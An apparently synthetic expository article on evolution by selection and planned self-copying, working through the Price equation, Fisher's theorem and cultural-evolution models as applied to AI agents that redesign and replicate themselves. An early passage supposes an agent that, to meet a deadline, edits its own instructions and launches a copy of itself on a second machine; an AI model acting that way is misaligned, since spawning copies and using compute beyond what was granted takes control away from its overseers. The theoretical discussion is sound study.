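# Blind selection and planned self-copying in models of evolving AI

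## What blind selection and planned self-copying are

In evolution by natural selection, some kinds of thing become more common than others because they leave more copies. Biologists worked out the mathematics of this process in the twentieth century for living organisms, whose inherited differences arise by unplanned mutation. Computer programs can evolve in the same sense. Taylor, Dorin and Korb point out in *Digital Genesis* (2015) that Darwin's argument seems to apply to any system with variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, whatever the system is made of. Some programs can now reason about what they are doing, and such a program could plan its own copying and redesign the copy. It is an open question whether the older mathematics still describes a population of such programs.

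### Two programs that copy themselves

In the late 1980s Steen Rasmussen and colleagues built VENUS, a simulation in which small machine-code programs share a computer's memory. They adapted it from Core Wars, a game in which programmers write programs that battle for memory space. *Artificial Life* (Farmer and Belin, 1991), an essay on the future of artificial organisms, describes their changes. Programs in VENUS could mutate, and each memory location received a steady supply of "resources". A program could run only where enough resources had collected. When the supply was large, primitive organisms that nobody had written appeared from a random (though structured) starting state, copied themselves and split. Such a program copies itself because programs that did not copy themselves died out, and it contains no representation of the copy or of the future.

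An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands and work through a task in many steps. Such an agent could copy itself because of what it expects the copy to do. For example, its user might want a large archive searched by morning. If the agent estimates that it will not finish before noon, it might remove everything the search does not require from its own instructions and start the trimmed version on a second machine.

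The two look alike from outside until copying stops being useful. If memory becomes scarce, the VENUS program keeps copying exactly as before, and the population changes only because its descendants dwindle. The agent can work out that a second machine would now use more resources than it saves, and refrain from copying itself. It has foresight, meaning that it chooses an action by representing the action's future consequences, including those for its own copies. Foresight does not require consciousness, and it can be mistaken. Copying alone does not prove foresight, since an agent might copy itself out of a habit that training happened to produce.

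### Replicators, heredity and fitness

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word *replicator* to the study of evolution in 1976, and in 1982 he defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". *Against Replicator Terminology* quotes this definition and objects that the word suggests near-perfect copying. For evolution to occur, copies must at least inherit what makes the original different from others, so a replicator is anything that gets copied and passes those differences on.

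A replicator can depend on other things to copy it. Genes replicate only with the help of elaborate molecular machinery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to a page on a photocopier, where people care about the text on the copies even though the machine does all the copying. An AI model that needs a data centre, and perhaps a person to start it, can also be a replicator.

Variation means that replicators differ from one another. Heredity means that descendants tend to share their parent's differences. An edit to a program's file, whenever someone makes it, appears in every later copy of that file. A dog that loses its tail, by contrast, still has puppies with tails, because the injury does not reach its genes.

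Selection occurs when some types leave more descendants than others. A type's fitness is its expected number of descendants per generation, or the share of resources that its descendants receive. Suppose a memory holds 90 programs of type A and 10 of type B. In each generation, every type A program leaves two copies, every type B program leaves three, and the originals disappear. Type B grows from 10% of the population to about 46% after five generations and about 86% after ten, without any program comparing itself with another. If the memory fills up and the system deletes programs at random, the expected shares stay close to these figures as long as the population is large.

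Copies do not always match their parents. A transmission kernel, usually written Q, is a table of the probabilities that a parent of one type produces a descendant of another. If one in twenty copies of B comes out as an A, the B-to-A entry is 0.05. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, applies fitness and Q to AI systems that design their successors. Fitness becomes the amount of computing resource that people allot to a program's descendants, and Q holds the probabilities of the designs that the program proposes. Fitness therefore does not measure merit, since a worthless program has high fitness if its evaluators mistakenly favour it.

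### What "blind" means

The word *blind* describes how variants arise in relation to their usefulness. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, sets out the definitions that biologists and philosophers use, of which Elliott Sober's is the most exact. Let u be the probability that type A mutates into type a, v the probability of the reverse, and w(A) and w(a) the fitnesses of the two types. Mutation is directed if u > v *because* w(a) > w(A). Otherwise it is undirected, which is what biologists mean by blind.

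Whether variation is blind or directed depends on its cause, which can't be determined from the rates of change alone. Suppose type A changes into type a ten times as often as a changes back. The variation is blind if the chemistry of the molecule produces that imbalance, even if a happens to be the better type, but directed if a designer produces it because they expect a to do better.

Blind changes can differ greatly in probability, as they do in human DNA. Where the chemical letter C comes directly before a G, the C often carries a chemical tag that makes it prone to decay into a T. *Mutation saturation for fitness effects at human CpG sites* gives this decay as the likely reason for the high mutation rate there. *New observations on maternal age effect on germline de novo mutations*, an analysis of 26,939 new mutations, found that transitions (swaps between chemically similar letters)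 occur at these sites at 13.1 times the rate elsewhere. These changes are still blind, because the chemistry doesn't depend on whether the new letter would help the child who inherits it.

A body's history can also restrict which variations appear without directing them. In Kronfeldner's example, a lineage that already has a half-wing is very unlikely to produce an arm in its place. Past selection built that restriction, whereas directed variation would have to respond to what is useful now.

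Variation can be directed to different degrees. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called variation and selection "decoupled" when the causes that produce a variant are unrelated to the causes that preserve it. When the two are fully coupled, every new variant is an improvement, so no selection is needed. Kronfeldner argues that a partially coupled process can still be Darwinian in a wide sense, because something must still sort the good variants from the bad. A designer whose designs sometimes fail is an example of partial coupling, which is one reason to expect that evolutionary theory may still apply when variants are planned.

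The biologists' meaning of "blind" is the better one for asking what planning changes, because a rival usage from psychology, though coherent, covers both most engineering and a good deal of mutation. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who in 1960 described creative thought as blind variation followed by selective retention, later explained "blind" as "unjustified". Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, develops the idea by measuring blindness as the creator's lack of prior knowledge of whether an idea will prove useful. By that measure, an engineer who tries a well-reasoned but uncertain design is still partly blind.

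Variation is blind when a change's chance of occurring does not depend on whether it would help the replicator. Variation is directed when a change becomes more likely because a learner, a designer or a model predicts that it will serve an aim. A change can be both, since the aim may be unrelated to fitness. For example, an engineer may rewrite a program to make its answers more accurate, while customers copy whichever version is cheapest to run. If accuracy is unrelated to cost, the engineer's changes are directed at accuracy but blind with respect to fitness.

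### Three places where reasoning can enter

Reasoning can shape which variants arise, which of them stay, and whether and when copying happens. It can easily shape one of these without the others, though people often speak of "directed evolution" as if they went together. Random changes almost always broke the computer viruses of the 1980s, so, as Farmer and Belin observe, the viruses evolved mainly through human programmers, who wrote the new versions. Once released, however, a virus copied itself automatically whenever a disk made that possible. Human families are nearly the reverse, since couples have long planned whether and when to have children but have had almost no control over which mutations the children carry.

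Dog breeding adds reasoning mainly in the choice of which dogs to keep. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which the breeder works towards a preconceived idea of the breed, from unconscious selection, in which people preserve the animals they prize and destroy the rest. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes the passage in full. Both can transform a breed, though only methodical selection involves a plan for it. Much early domestication was probably unplanned, a view that *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* traces back to Darwin and his contemporaries. Breeders also control mating, though in the nineteenth century they could not write genes. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, specialists in that century came to define domestication by human control of reproduction.

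In human culture, people use reasoning to create variants as well as to choose among them. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, distinguish guided variation from content bias. In guided variation, a person alters a technique, usually for the better, and passes on the altered form. In content bias, a person compares the techniques already in use and adopts the one that seems best. Like natural selection, content bias stops working when everyone uses the same technique, because there is nothing to choose between, but guided variation still works. People may also invent or remember techniques that have no present use but could help if circumstances change, which *The fundamentals of cultural adaptation* treats as foresight.

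The designer of an AI system may itself be a machine. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. But a system that writes its own variants does not necessarily control what happens to them. In Harris's model, for example, the AI systems propose their descendants and humans decide which ones get computing power.

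| Case | Which variants are made | Which variants are kept | Whether and when to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild organisms | Not reasoned: mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Not reasoned: survival and reproduction | Not reasoned: physiology and instinct |
| Dog breeding | Mostly not reasoned: the breeder picks the parents, but mutation supplies the new genes | Reasoned by the breeder, when there is a plan for the breed | Reasoned by the breeder |
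| Human culture | Partly reasoned: deliberate improvements alongside slips and accidents | Partly reasoned: comparison alongside imitation of the majority or the prestigious | Partly reasoned: deliberate teaching alongside casual imitation |
| AI systems improved by their developers | Reasoned by the developers, increasingly with AI systems | Reasoned by the developers, often by means of automatic tests | Reasoned by the developers |
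| Self-copying AI agent | Reasoned by the agent | Partly reasoned by the agent; people and the supply of computing settle the rest | Reasoned by the agent |

The bottom row differs from dog breeding in what is inherited, as well as in the amount of reasoning. Dogs don't inherit their breeder's judgement, but when an agent copies itself, the copy inherits the judgement that led to the copying, possibly in altered form. A change to the agent can therefore alter how its descendants design, test and time their own copies. Culture is partly similar, since people hand down standards for judging ideas along with the ideas.

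### Farmer and Belin's forecast

Doyne Farmer, then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin wrote their essay for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers where present efforts might lead in fifty to a hundred years. They answered that humans would initially design a new class of organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve "under at least partial conscious control".

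Farmer and Belin wrote that biological evolution works through small random changes, and that animals do not pass on to their young the muscles or wisdom they acquire in their lifetimes. In cultures, people pass on what they acquire directly, and they innovate by conscious design instead of random guessing. Farmer and Belin credited these two differences for the speed of human history, which in perhaps fifty thousand years had given people the ability to reach the moon. Artificial organisms would extend both to their own physical make-up. A giraffe of this kind would realise that longer necks would be good for its offspring and do the genetic engineering, whereas in the theory of the French naturalist Lamarck, a giraffe has long-necked young because it stretched its own neck.

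They expected control to shift in stages. People would first modify the "genomes" of artificial organisms for commercial purposes, much as manufacturers revise car blueprints. Control could then pass to the products themselves, and self-modification would become more feasible as they grew more intelligent. In 1990, they thought the missing piece was software, especially programs that could write other programs and pursue goals in ill-defined surroundings. AI coding agents now do both.

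The essay contains no equations for any of this, and its case for great speed is an analogy with culture. It also conflates Lamarckian inheritance with directed evolution, which later work has had to separate. *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity* (2016) illustrates the difference with two examples. A wound that reappeared in an animal's offspring would be Lamarckian inheritance, while a "designer baby" would be directed evolution. By that test, the engineering giraffe is not Lamarckian, because it has acquired nothing. The distinction affects predictions because inheritance of learning passes on whatever the parent picked up, including bad habits, whereas design can introduce a trait that no ancestor had.

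Lo and Zhao model blind selection and planned self-copying separately, and credit Farmer and Belin with anticipating the subject. They use the term *agent-directed evolution* only when agents generate and test variants of themselves and choose how much to search. In their model, the agent decides how many variants to try, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

Planning may not require new mathematics, although the giraffe example suggests that it does. The Price equation, the general formula for how a population's average trait changes, has a term for descendants that differ from their parents, and a formula of that kind may apply regardless of why they differ. Harris similarly sets machines' intentions aside as unhelpful and treats the successors that a program proposes as a mechanical property of the program. On this view, foresight would change the numbers in Q but not the theory. But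 Harris also acknowledges that the model does not let programs adapt their designs to the current population or to the people who allocate the computing, which an agent with foresight might do.

Do the equations of evolution still hold when the replicators' own reasoning shapes what varies, what persists and when copying happens? What would a theory of reasoning replicators need to include that existing theories don't?

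## What the Price equation says when variation is planned

George Price published the equation that bears his name in 1970 and a more general version in 1972. It splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into two parts. The selection term comes from some types leaving more descendants than others, and the transmission term comes from descendants differing from their parents. A program that redesigns its own copies affects the transmission term. The equation holds whatever the redesign does because it is a mathematical identity, and for that reason biologists disagree about whether it explains anything.

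### The selection-mutation model

The equation follows in a few lines from a standard model of mutation and selection, which Harris reviews before replacing its fixed list of types with a branching tree of AI designs. Write y(t) for the number of individuals of each type in generation t. F is a table with each type's fitness on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Q is the transmission kernel. Then

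y(t+1) = QFy(t)

Multiplying by F gives the number of descendants each type leaves, and multiplying by Q then sorts those descendants into types. Each column of Q covers one type of parent and adds up to 1, because every descendant belongs to some type.

A type's share of the population is its number divided by the total. A shortage of resources may shrink the total, but in this model the shares depend only on the starting population, the fitnesses and Q.

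### Deriving the equation

Let xᵢ be the current share of type i in the population, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the population's mean fitness. Let zᵢ be the value of any numerical trait of type i, such as speed, and z̄ the population mean of that trait.

1. Parents of type i produce a fraction sᵢ = xᵢfᵢ/f̄ of all descendants.
2. The descendants of a type i parent have an average trait of z′ᵢ = Σⱼ Qⱼᵢzⱼ, where Qⱼᵢ is the probability that such a parent produces a descendant of type j. The new population mean is therefore Σᵢ sᵢz′ᵢ.
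3. Subtract the old mean, Σᵢ xᵢzᵢ, and then both add and subtract Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ. The change in the mean becomes Σᵢ (sᵢ − xᵢ)zᵢ + Σᵢ sᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ).
4. By step 1, sᵢ − xᵢ equals xᵢ(fᵢ/f̄ − 1). Relative fitness, fᵢ/f̄, averages 1 across the population, so Σᵢ (sᵢ − xᵢ)zᵢ is the covariance of relative fitness with the trait.

The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σᵢ sᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if types with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The remaining sum is the transmission term, which is the average difference between parents and their descendants, weighted by each parent's number of descendants.

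No step depends on why Q has the entries it has. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) describes the transmission term as covering everything selection leaves out, such as a lightning strike or a new source of food. A deliberate redesign also belongs in that term.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the geneticist and statistician R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. One version of it is a special case of the Price equation. Take fitness itself as the trait, and suppose that every descendant is identical to its parent. The transmission term is then zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

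Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄

Variance is never negative, so mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types remain. It then stops rising because perfect copying never produces a new type.

Many biologists instead read the theorem as describing one part of the change in fitness. *The Price equation program* (2018) divides each individual's fitness into a portion that can be predicted from its genes and a portion that comes from its surroundings and does not reach its offspring. Only the variance of the genetic portion counts towards the change that natural selection passes on. On this reading, the theorem can hold while total mean fitness falls, because other causes may outweigh selection. Fisher called those other causes "environment", a word that Frank finds confusing because it covers everything except selection. A program's redesign of its own copies would count as environment in that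 sense.

### One population, three ways of copying

Suppose half the programs in a population are costly to run and half are cheap. Customers prefer the cheap ones, so a costly program leaves one descendant and a cheap program leaves three. Mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the selection term is +0.5. A quarter of the descendants have costly parents and three quarters have cheap ones. With perfect copying, mean fitness would rise to 2.5.

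If random errors now turn 10% of each type's descendants into the other type, a change from costly to cheap adds 2 to a descendant's fitness and the reverse subtracts 2. The transmission term is 0.25 × 0.1 × 2 − 0.75 × 0.1 × 2 = −0.1, and mean fitness rises only to 2.4. The errors are equally likely in both directions, but they reduce fitness on balance because most descendants have cheap parents, and an error can only lower those descendants' fitness.

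Suppose instead that the costly programs understand what customers want and make 80% of their descendants cheap, while the cheap programs copy themselves exactly. The transmission term is 0.25 × 0.8 × 2 = +0.4, and mean fitness rises to 2.9.

In the final case, the cheap programs rewrite half of their descendants to give more accurate answers, which makes those descendants costly, while the costly programs copy themselves exactly. The transmission term is −0.75 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.75. Mean fitness falls to 1.75, although customers favour the cheap programs just as much as before.

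| How descendants arise | Selection term | Transmission term | New mean fitness | New share of cheap programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind errors | +0.5 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 70% |
| Redesign aimed at fitness | +0.5 | +0.4 | 2.9 | 95% |
| Redesign aimed at accuracy | +0.5 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 37.5% |

The Price equation holds in all three cases, but forecasting any of the results from it requires knowing Q. Planning enters the calculation only through Q, so a copying fault with the same probabilities as the redesign aimed at fitness would also give +0.4.

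Biologists can often safely ignore the transmission term. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains that the term is usually close to zero because DNA is copied faithfully and mutations are random with respect to function. A steady trend in an inherited trait is then good evidence of selection. But in human culture, people alter what they learn, sometimes deliberately (guided variation), and their alterations tend to go in consistent directions.

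Nettle demonstrated the difficulty by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five members of the previous generation. The trait was the entropy of a song, roughly how unpredictable it is. Graphs from three simulations show almost the same decline in average entropy, but selection played a different role in each. In the first, selection caused the decline because singers of predictable songs attracted more learners, who reproduced the entropy of what they heard without bias. In the second, selection played no part because learners chose their teachers at random, and entropy fell because they simplified the songs a little. In the third, selection opposed the decline because elaborate songs brought prestige and more learners, but the learners simplified the songs so much that entropy still fell.

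Continued improvement in a population of self-redesigning programs would be just as ambiguous. To separate selection from redesign, an observer would need to know which program produced which and how each descendant differed from its parent.

### Dividing the credit

Even with full records, the division of credit between selection and transmission is partly a convention. When the costly programs redesigned their descendants for fitness, mean fitness rose by 0.9, and the Price equation assigns 0.5 of that to selection and 0.4 to transmission. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes the equation as a product rule for finite differences. A shop's takings, which are price times quantity, are a familiar example of such a rule. If price and quantity both rise, some of the extra money exists only because they rose together, and an accountant could credit it to either one.

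The usual Price equation counts this joint effect as transmission. Frank also gives a version that counts it as selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z′) + Σᵢ xᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

In the alternative version, the transmission term averages the changes over all parents equally, however many descendants they leave. In the same example, it becomes +0.8 and the selection term shrinks to +0.1, because once most of the costly programs' descendants are cheap, it hardly matters which parents leave more descendants. With blind errors, this version gives +0.4 for selection and zero for transmission, so the errors no longer appear to do harm on average.

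The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly prefers this alternative because it keeps fitness out of the transmission term. Frank sees uses for both, but gives an example in which the alternative misleads. Suppose that very sick organisms would pass on badly altered traits if they reproduced, but never do. The alternative transmission term includes those alterations even though no descendant has them. The same problem would arise with an AI system that proposed terrible successors but never received the computing power to run them. The usual version is better for describing what happened, while the alternative is better for judging how good the population's designers are before anyone selects among them.

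Both versions assume that every descendant has an ancestor in the population, so they don't cover designs imported from elsewhere. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith extended the equation to include such newcomers, and Frank gives a simplified form. If a fraction p of the new population has no ancestor, the total change is 1 − p times the ordinary change, plus p times the difference between the newcomers' average and the old average. In the example with blind errors, suppose that imported programs with a fitness of 5 make up 20% of the next generation. Mean fitness then rises by 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.92. If an AI agent writes a program from scratch, the theorist has to decide whether to count that program as the agent's descendant or as a newcomer.

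### Why one step does not give the next

A description of a population is dynamically sufficient if the next step can be computed from the present state alone. The Price equation gives the new mean, which is rarely enough to compute the next one. For example, a population of programs that all have fitness 2 has the same mean fitness as one split evenly between fitness 1 and fitness 3. With perfect copying, the mean of the uniform population stays at 2, while the mean of the mixed one rises to 2.5 after one step.

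Even the complete distribution of fitness may not be enough. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, notes that it suffices in the special case where no two types have the same fitness. Otherwise, equally fit types may produce quite different descendants. For example, two programs might do their paid work equally well even though only one is good at designing programs.

*On mathematical theory of selection* (2008) explains that the Price equation is insufficient because it is an identity, and shows how to solve it given a model and a starting distribution. The selection-mutation model can serve as that model. If fitness and Q stay fixed, one can apply y(t+1) = QFy(t) for any number of generations. With blind errors, the mean fitness of the costly and cheap programs settles at about 2.72, where the errors cancel the gains from selection. Redesign aimed at fitness brings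 the mean ever closer to 3. Redesign aimed at accuracy lowers it to 1.5, with three costly programs for every cheap one. At that point the selection term is +0.5 and the transmission term is −0.5, so customers still favour the cheap programs in every generation, but those programs do not become more common.

Q can decide which types win in the long run even when variation is blind. Harris considers types spread over a continuous space of d dimensions, in which fitness falls away from a peak of height h along a bell curve of width s. Mutation moves descendants a random distance, with a typical size of σ in each dimension. The long-run growth factor of a population on the peak is

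λ = h × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2), where ν = σ²/s²

In two dimensions, a peak of height 10 that is as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 1) gives a growth factor of about 3.8. A peak half as high but ten times as wide gives about 4.5, so its population eventually takes over. On the narrow peak, most descendants mutate into types with low fitness. Biologists call this effect the survival of the flattest, and Harris cites experiments on virus evolution that confirm it. With exact copying, the population on the higher peak would take over instead, because without mutation the growth factor equals the height of the peak.

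Assuming a fixed Q is reasonable for molecules but doubtful for planners, who can change their minds. Suppose that redesign aimed at fitness has just raised the programs' mean fitness to 2.9. The next mean is 2.99 if the programs continue in the same way, but 1.98 if they switch to redesign aimed at accuracy. The Price equation will fit either outcome afterwards, but we can't tell from the first generation's figures which will occur. A forecast requires a rule for how Q changes. If that rule depends only on the present population, adding it makes the model dynamically sufficient again, though the model's long-run behaviour may be much harder to work out.

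### Does the equation explain anything?

The economist Matthijs van Veelen has argued for two decades that the Price equation explains less than its users claim. In a 2012 article, he and three colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one goal more than your opponent.

The most concrete objection is to reading the regression slope in the Price equation as a trait's effect on fitness, as many users naturally do. Price showed that the selection term equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against the trait. To test whether this slope measures the trait's effect, van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, generated an artificial population with 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values between 0 and 1. Fitness depended only on the square of the trait,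 so the true linear effect was zero. The Price equation balanced perfectly but gave a slope of 0.984. A version of the equation based on a curve gave 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared effect, close to the true values of 0 and 1.

van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, derives a separate identity of this kind for every statistical model that includes a constant and a linear term. All of them balance on all data, so the fact that one of them balances is no evidence that its coefficients mean anything. As a joke, van Veelen divides the covariance by Planck's constant times the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest, and then multiplies by the same quantity. The equation still holds. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that reading meaning into such coefficients has done real damage to research on social evolution.

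Small populations add another difficulty. Van Veelen imagines two parents, one of which carries a gene. The carrier has one or three offspring and the other parent has none or two, with equal probability in each case. The Price equation is exact in each of the four possible outcomes. But replacing each quantity in the regression form with its expected value gives an average rise of 1/6 in the gene's share, when the correct figure is 7/30. The discrepancy vanishes in very large populations, which the selection-mutation model in effect assumes, but it could matter for a handful of AI agents.

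Defenders accept that the equation is a tautology. Frank called it one in 1995, and argues that the critics confuse a general theory with models of particular cases. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, answers the football comparison by noting that a child learning the game needs to be told that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. In Gardner's view, the Price equation similarly defines selection and was never meant to predict it. A specific model could not provide this definition, because selection also occurs where the model's assumptions fail. Gardner adds that the regression slope gives the right amount of selection no matter how badly the straight line fits.

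Van Veelen does not dispute the amount of change, and agrees with Frank that dynamic sufficiency is a property of models and not of the equation. They disagree about whether the terms explain why a population changed. Van Veelen is right that a slope of 0.984 poorly describes an effect that is really zero. But this objection concerns the regression form, and it does not apply to the two types of program. When a trait has only two values, a straight line can pass through the average fitness of both, and van Veelen makes an exception for such traits. Calling the new equation "generalized" is also an overstatement. A reviewer of *The general version of Hamilton's rule* pointed out that its covariance form covers only cases that Price's own already covers, and van Veelen agreed but could not think of a better word.

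According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. The two types of program illustrate the problem. After one generation of blind errors, the selection term drops from +0.5 to +0.35 only because the types' shares of the population have changed, even though each type has the same fitness as before.

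When variation is planned, the transmission term has a similar limitation. It is useful for measuring how much redesign contributed in one generation, but it doesn't explain that contribution. A value of +0.4 might come from a designer's insight, imitation of a rival or luck. Explaining it requires a model of how the designers produce Q.

### What Q needs in order to beat random search

Altenberg used Price's mathematics to work out what such a Q must be like in genetic algorithms. These programs keep a population of candidate solutions to a problem, usually as strings of symbols, copy the better ones more often, and recombine or mutate the copies. Many researchers explained the success of these algorithms with the Schema Theorem, which the computer scientist John Holland published in 1975. A schema is a pattern that fixes some positions in the string and leaves the others open. According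 to the theorem, short schemata with above-average fitness spread exponentially while they are rare.

Altenberg objected that the spread of existing patterns does not make the new strings any good. For example, one string might have high fitness while all the others have the same low fitness. Once the algorithm has found the high-fitness string, the schemata in it spread as Holland's theorem predicts, but recombining it with other strings mostly produces more low-fitness strings.

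Altenberg therefore applied Price's theorem to a different trait, which equals 1 if an individual's fitness is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. The population mean of this trait is the share of individuals above the threshold. If the threshold is high, that share is the upper tail of the fitness distribution, where any progress beyond the current best must appear. For parents that reproduce alone, the result is:

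new share above the threshold = share if all parents reproduced equally + Cov(parent's relative fitness, share of its offspring above the threshold)

Evolution does better than random search only if the total exceeds the share of random candidates that would clear the threshold. This can happen because offspring are better than random candidates whoever their parents are, or because fitter parents have more offspring in the upper tail.

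In the example of the costly and cheap programs, planning greatly changes how much of the result comes from the covariance. Assume that the threshold is 2, so only cheap programs pass, and that random search would produce a cheap program half the time. With blind errors, equal reproduction would also make 50% of the offspring cheap, so the whole advantage over random search comes from the covariance, which adds 20 percentage points. With redesign aimed at fitness, equal reproduction would already make 90% cheap, and the covariance adds only 5 points. With redesign aimed at accuracy, equal reproduction would make 25% cheap and the covariance adds 12.5 points, for a total of 37.5%, which is worse than random search.

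A program's best offspring can be fitter than it is even when its average offspring is less fit. Suppose that a cautious program with fitness 3 always copies itself exactly. A bold program with the same fitness produces nine failures with fitness 1 for every success with fitness 5. The bold program's offspring have a mean fitness of only 1.4, so its transmission term is strongly negative. Yet only the bold program produces anything better than itself, an ability that Altenberg calls evolvability. If its successes copy themselves exactly, their descendants will eventually outnumber those of the cautious program. Judging designers by the average quality of their designs would therefore wrongly favour the cautious program.

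Altenberg concludes that genetic algorithms get their power from "knowledge" of the fitness function, explicit or implicit, in the transmission function. Without it, they should be expected to do no better than random search. Blind copying can contain this knowledge implicitly, because if offspring resemble their parents, a parent's success is evidence that its offspring will succeed, even though nothing in the process represents that fact. A planner can have explicit knowledge and use it to produce good variants before selection has acted. But the planner has to know what gets copied, which in the example was low cost rather than accuracy.

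## Models of directed change made for human culture

People think about the techniques they copy, so researchers of cultural evolution had to model directed variation mathematically decades before programs could redesign themselves. In their models, the replicator is a technique, a word or a story, and the people who learn it do the reasoning. These models specify how descendants differ from their parents, which the Price equation does not.

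### Guided variation

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson devoted a chapter of *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) to guided variation. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, give a compact version. Each learner observes a random member of the previous generation and then moves a fraction a of the way from the observed trait towards θ, the best value in the current environment. If learners start entirely from what they observe, and not partly from an inborn habit, the population's average trait x̄ follows the rule

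x̄(t+1) = (1 − a)x̄(t) + aθ

Lo and Zhao's learning rule for AI agents has the same form.

Suppose that every fisherman uses a 10 mm hook, that all of them think 20 mm is best, and that each learner copies an existing hook but lengthens it by a fifth of the gap to 20 mm. The average hook grows to 12 mm, 13.6 mm and 14.9 mm over three generations, and to 18.9 mm after ten. Selection could not have started this change, because all the hooks were the same length at the beginning and nobody could choose a longer one to copy.

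The average changes by a(θ − x̄) each generation. That amount depends on the distance to the target, not on differences between fishermen. The selection term in the Price equation is zero when all the hooks are alike, so the transmission term accounts for the whole change.

Guided variation also reduces the differences that selection depends on. If every learner moves a fifth of the way to the same target, each generation shrinks the gaps between hooks to 80% of their size and the variance to 64%. After five generations, only about 11% of the variance remains, unless copying errors or disagreements about the target restore it.

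Boyd and Richerson take θ to be the true optimum, but the algebra is the same if θ is mistaken. If θ is 20 mm but 15 mm hooks catch the most fish, the average passes 15 mm in the fourth generation and continues towards 20 mm.

Selection and guided variation also differ in timing. In a simulation from the textbook chapter *Biased transmission*, people using technique B switch to technique A one time in ten when they meet someone who uses it. If p is the share of people using A, it rises on average by 0.1p(1 − p) per generation. If one in ten B users instead worked out A on their own, the rise would be 0.1(1 − p).

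| Generation | Share using A, by selective copying | Share using A, by guided variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 65% |
| 50 | 56% | 99.5% |

If nobody used A at the start, selective copying would keep its share at zero, while guided variation would still bring it to 10% in one generation. When A does spread by selective copying, its share follows an s-shaped curve with a slow start, whereas under guided variation it rises fastest at the beginning. According to the chapter, other processes can also produce s-shaped curves, so the shape is weak evidence of selection.

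Natural selection has trouble producing the ability to build on other people's improvements. Boyd and Richerson show that when imitation is rare, it can spread only if

(1 − γ)aH > C

where γ is the chance that the environment changes in a given generation, H measures how far such a change leaves the population from the optimum, and C is the cost of being able to imitate. The product aH is the benefit of a single generation of individual learning, because a rare imitator can copy only people who learned alone. The larger benefit, from improvements that accumulate over many generations, arrives once imitation is common. Natural selection cannot favour imitation for the sake of that later benefit, whereas an agent with foresight could in principle accept the cost in advance.

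### Cultural fitness

*Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (El Mouden and colleagues, 2014) applies the Price equation to culture by changing what counts as a descendant. A person's cultural descendants are the people who learn from them, whether or not they are relatives. Cultural fitness, the number of such descendants, replaces f, and the equation otherwise stays the same. A learner with several teachers counts as a fraction of a descendant for each teacher, in proportion to that teacher's influence.

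A custom can raise cultural fitness while lowering genetic fitness. Suppose 10 people in a village of 100 follow a custom that leaves them half as many children as their neighbours but attracts three times as many pupils. If pupils copy faithfully, 25% of the next generation will follow the custom. If the custom passed only from parent to child, about 5% would. El Mouden and colleagues conclude that genes and culture then evolve against each other, because genetic selection favours minds that resist such customs. Like Nettle, they argue that the transmission term matters much more for culture than for genes.

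An AI system can also have more than one line of descent. If developers train a new model on an old model's answers, the old model's habits may spread even though nobody copies its weights (the numbers that training sets). The habits and the weights then have different fitnesses, so a theorist has to specify which is the replicator.

### Evolutionary causal matrices

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, argue that people often reconstruct what they observe instead of copying it. A student taking notes, for example, corrects the lecturer's spelling mistakes. If most people alter a word or practice in the same direction, its versions converge on a particular form, called an attractor. Claidière et al. treat guided variation as one cause of this convergence, as when fishermen imagine how a hook of a different size would work.

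Their formal tool is the evolutionary causal matrix, a table of the effects that each type has on the future number of every type. The entry I(X,Y) is the average number of extra items of type Y at the next step that result from one item of type X now. If F(X) is the present frequency of type X, the next share of type Y is

Σ_X F(X)I(X,Y) / Σ_X Σ_Z F(X)I(X,Z)

In one example, a community has borrowed the Latin word "data", and people can pronounce it in a Latin way ("dah-ta") or in a way that suits English better ("day-ta").

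| | "dah-ta" at the next step | "day-ta" at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dah-ta" now | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" now | 0.1 | 5 |

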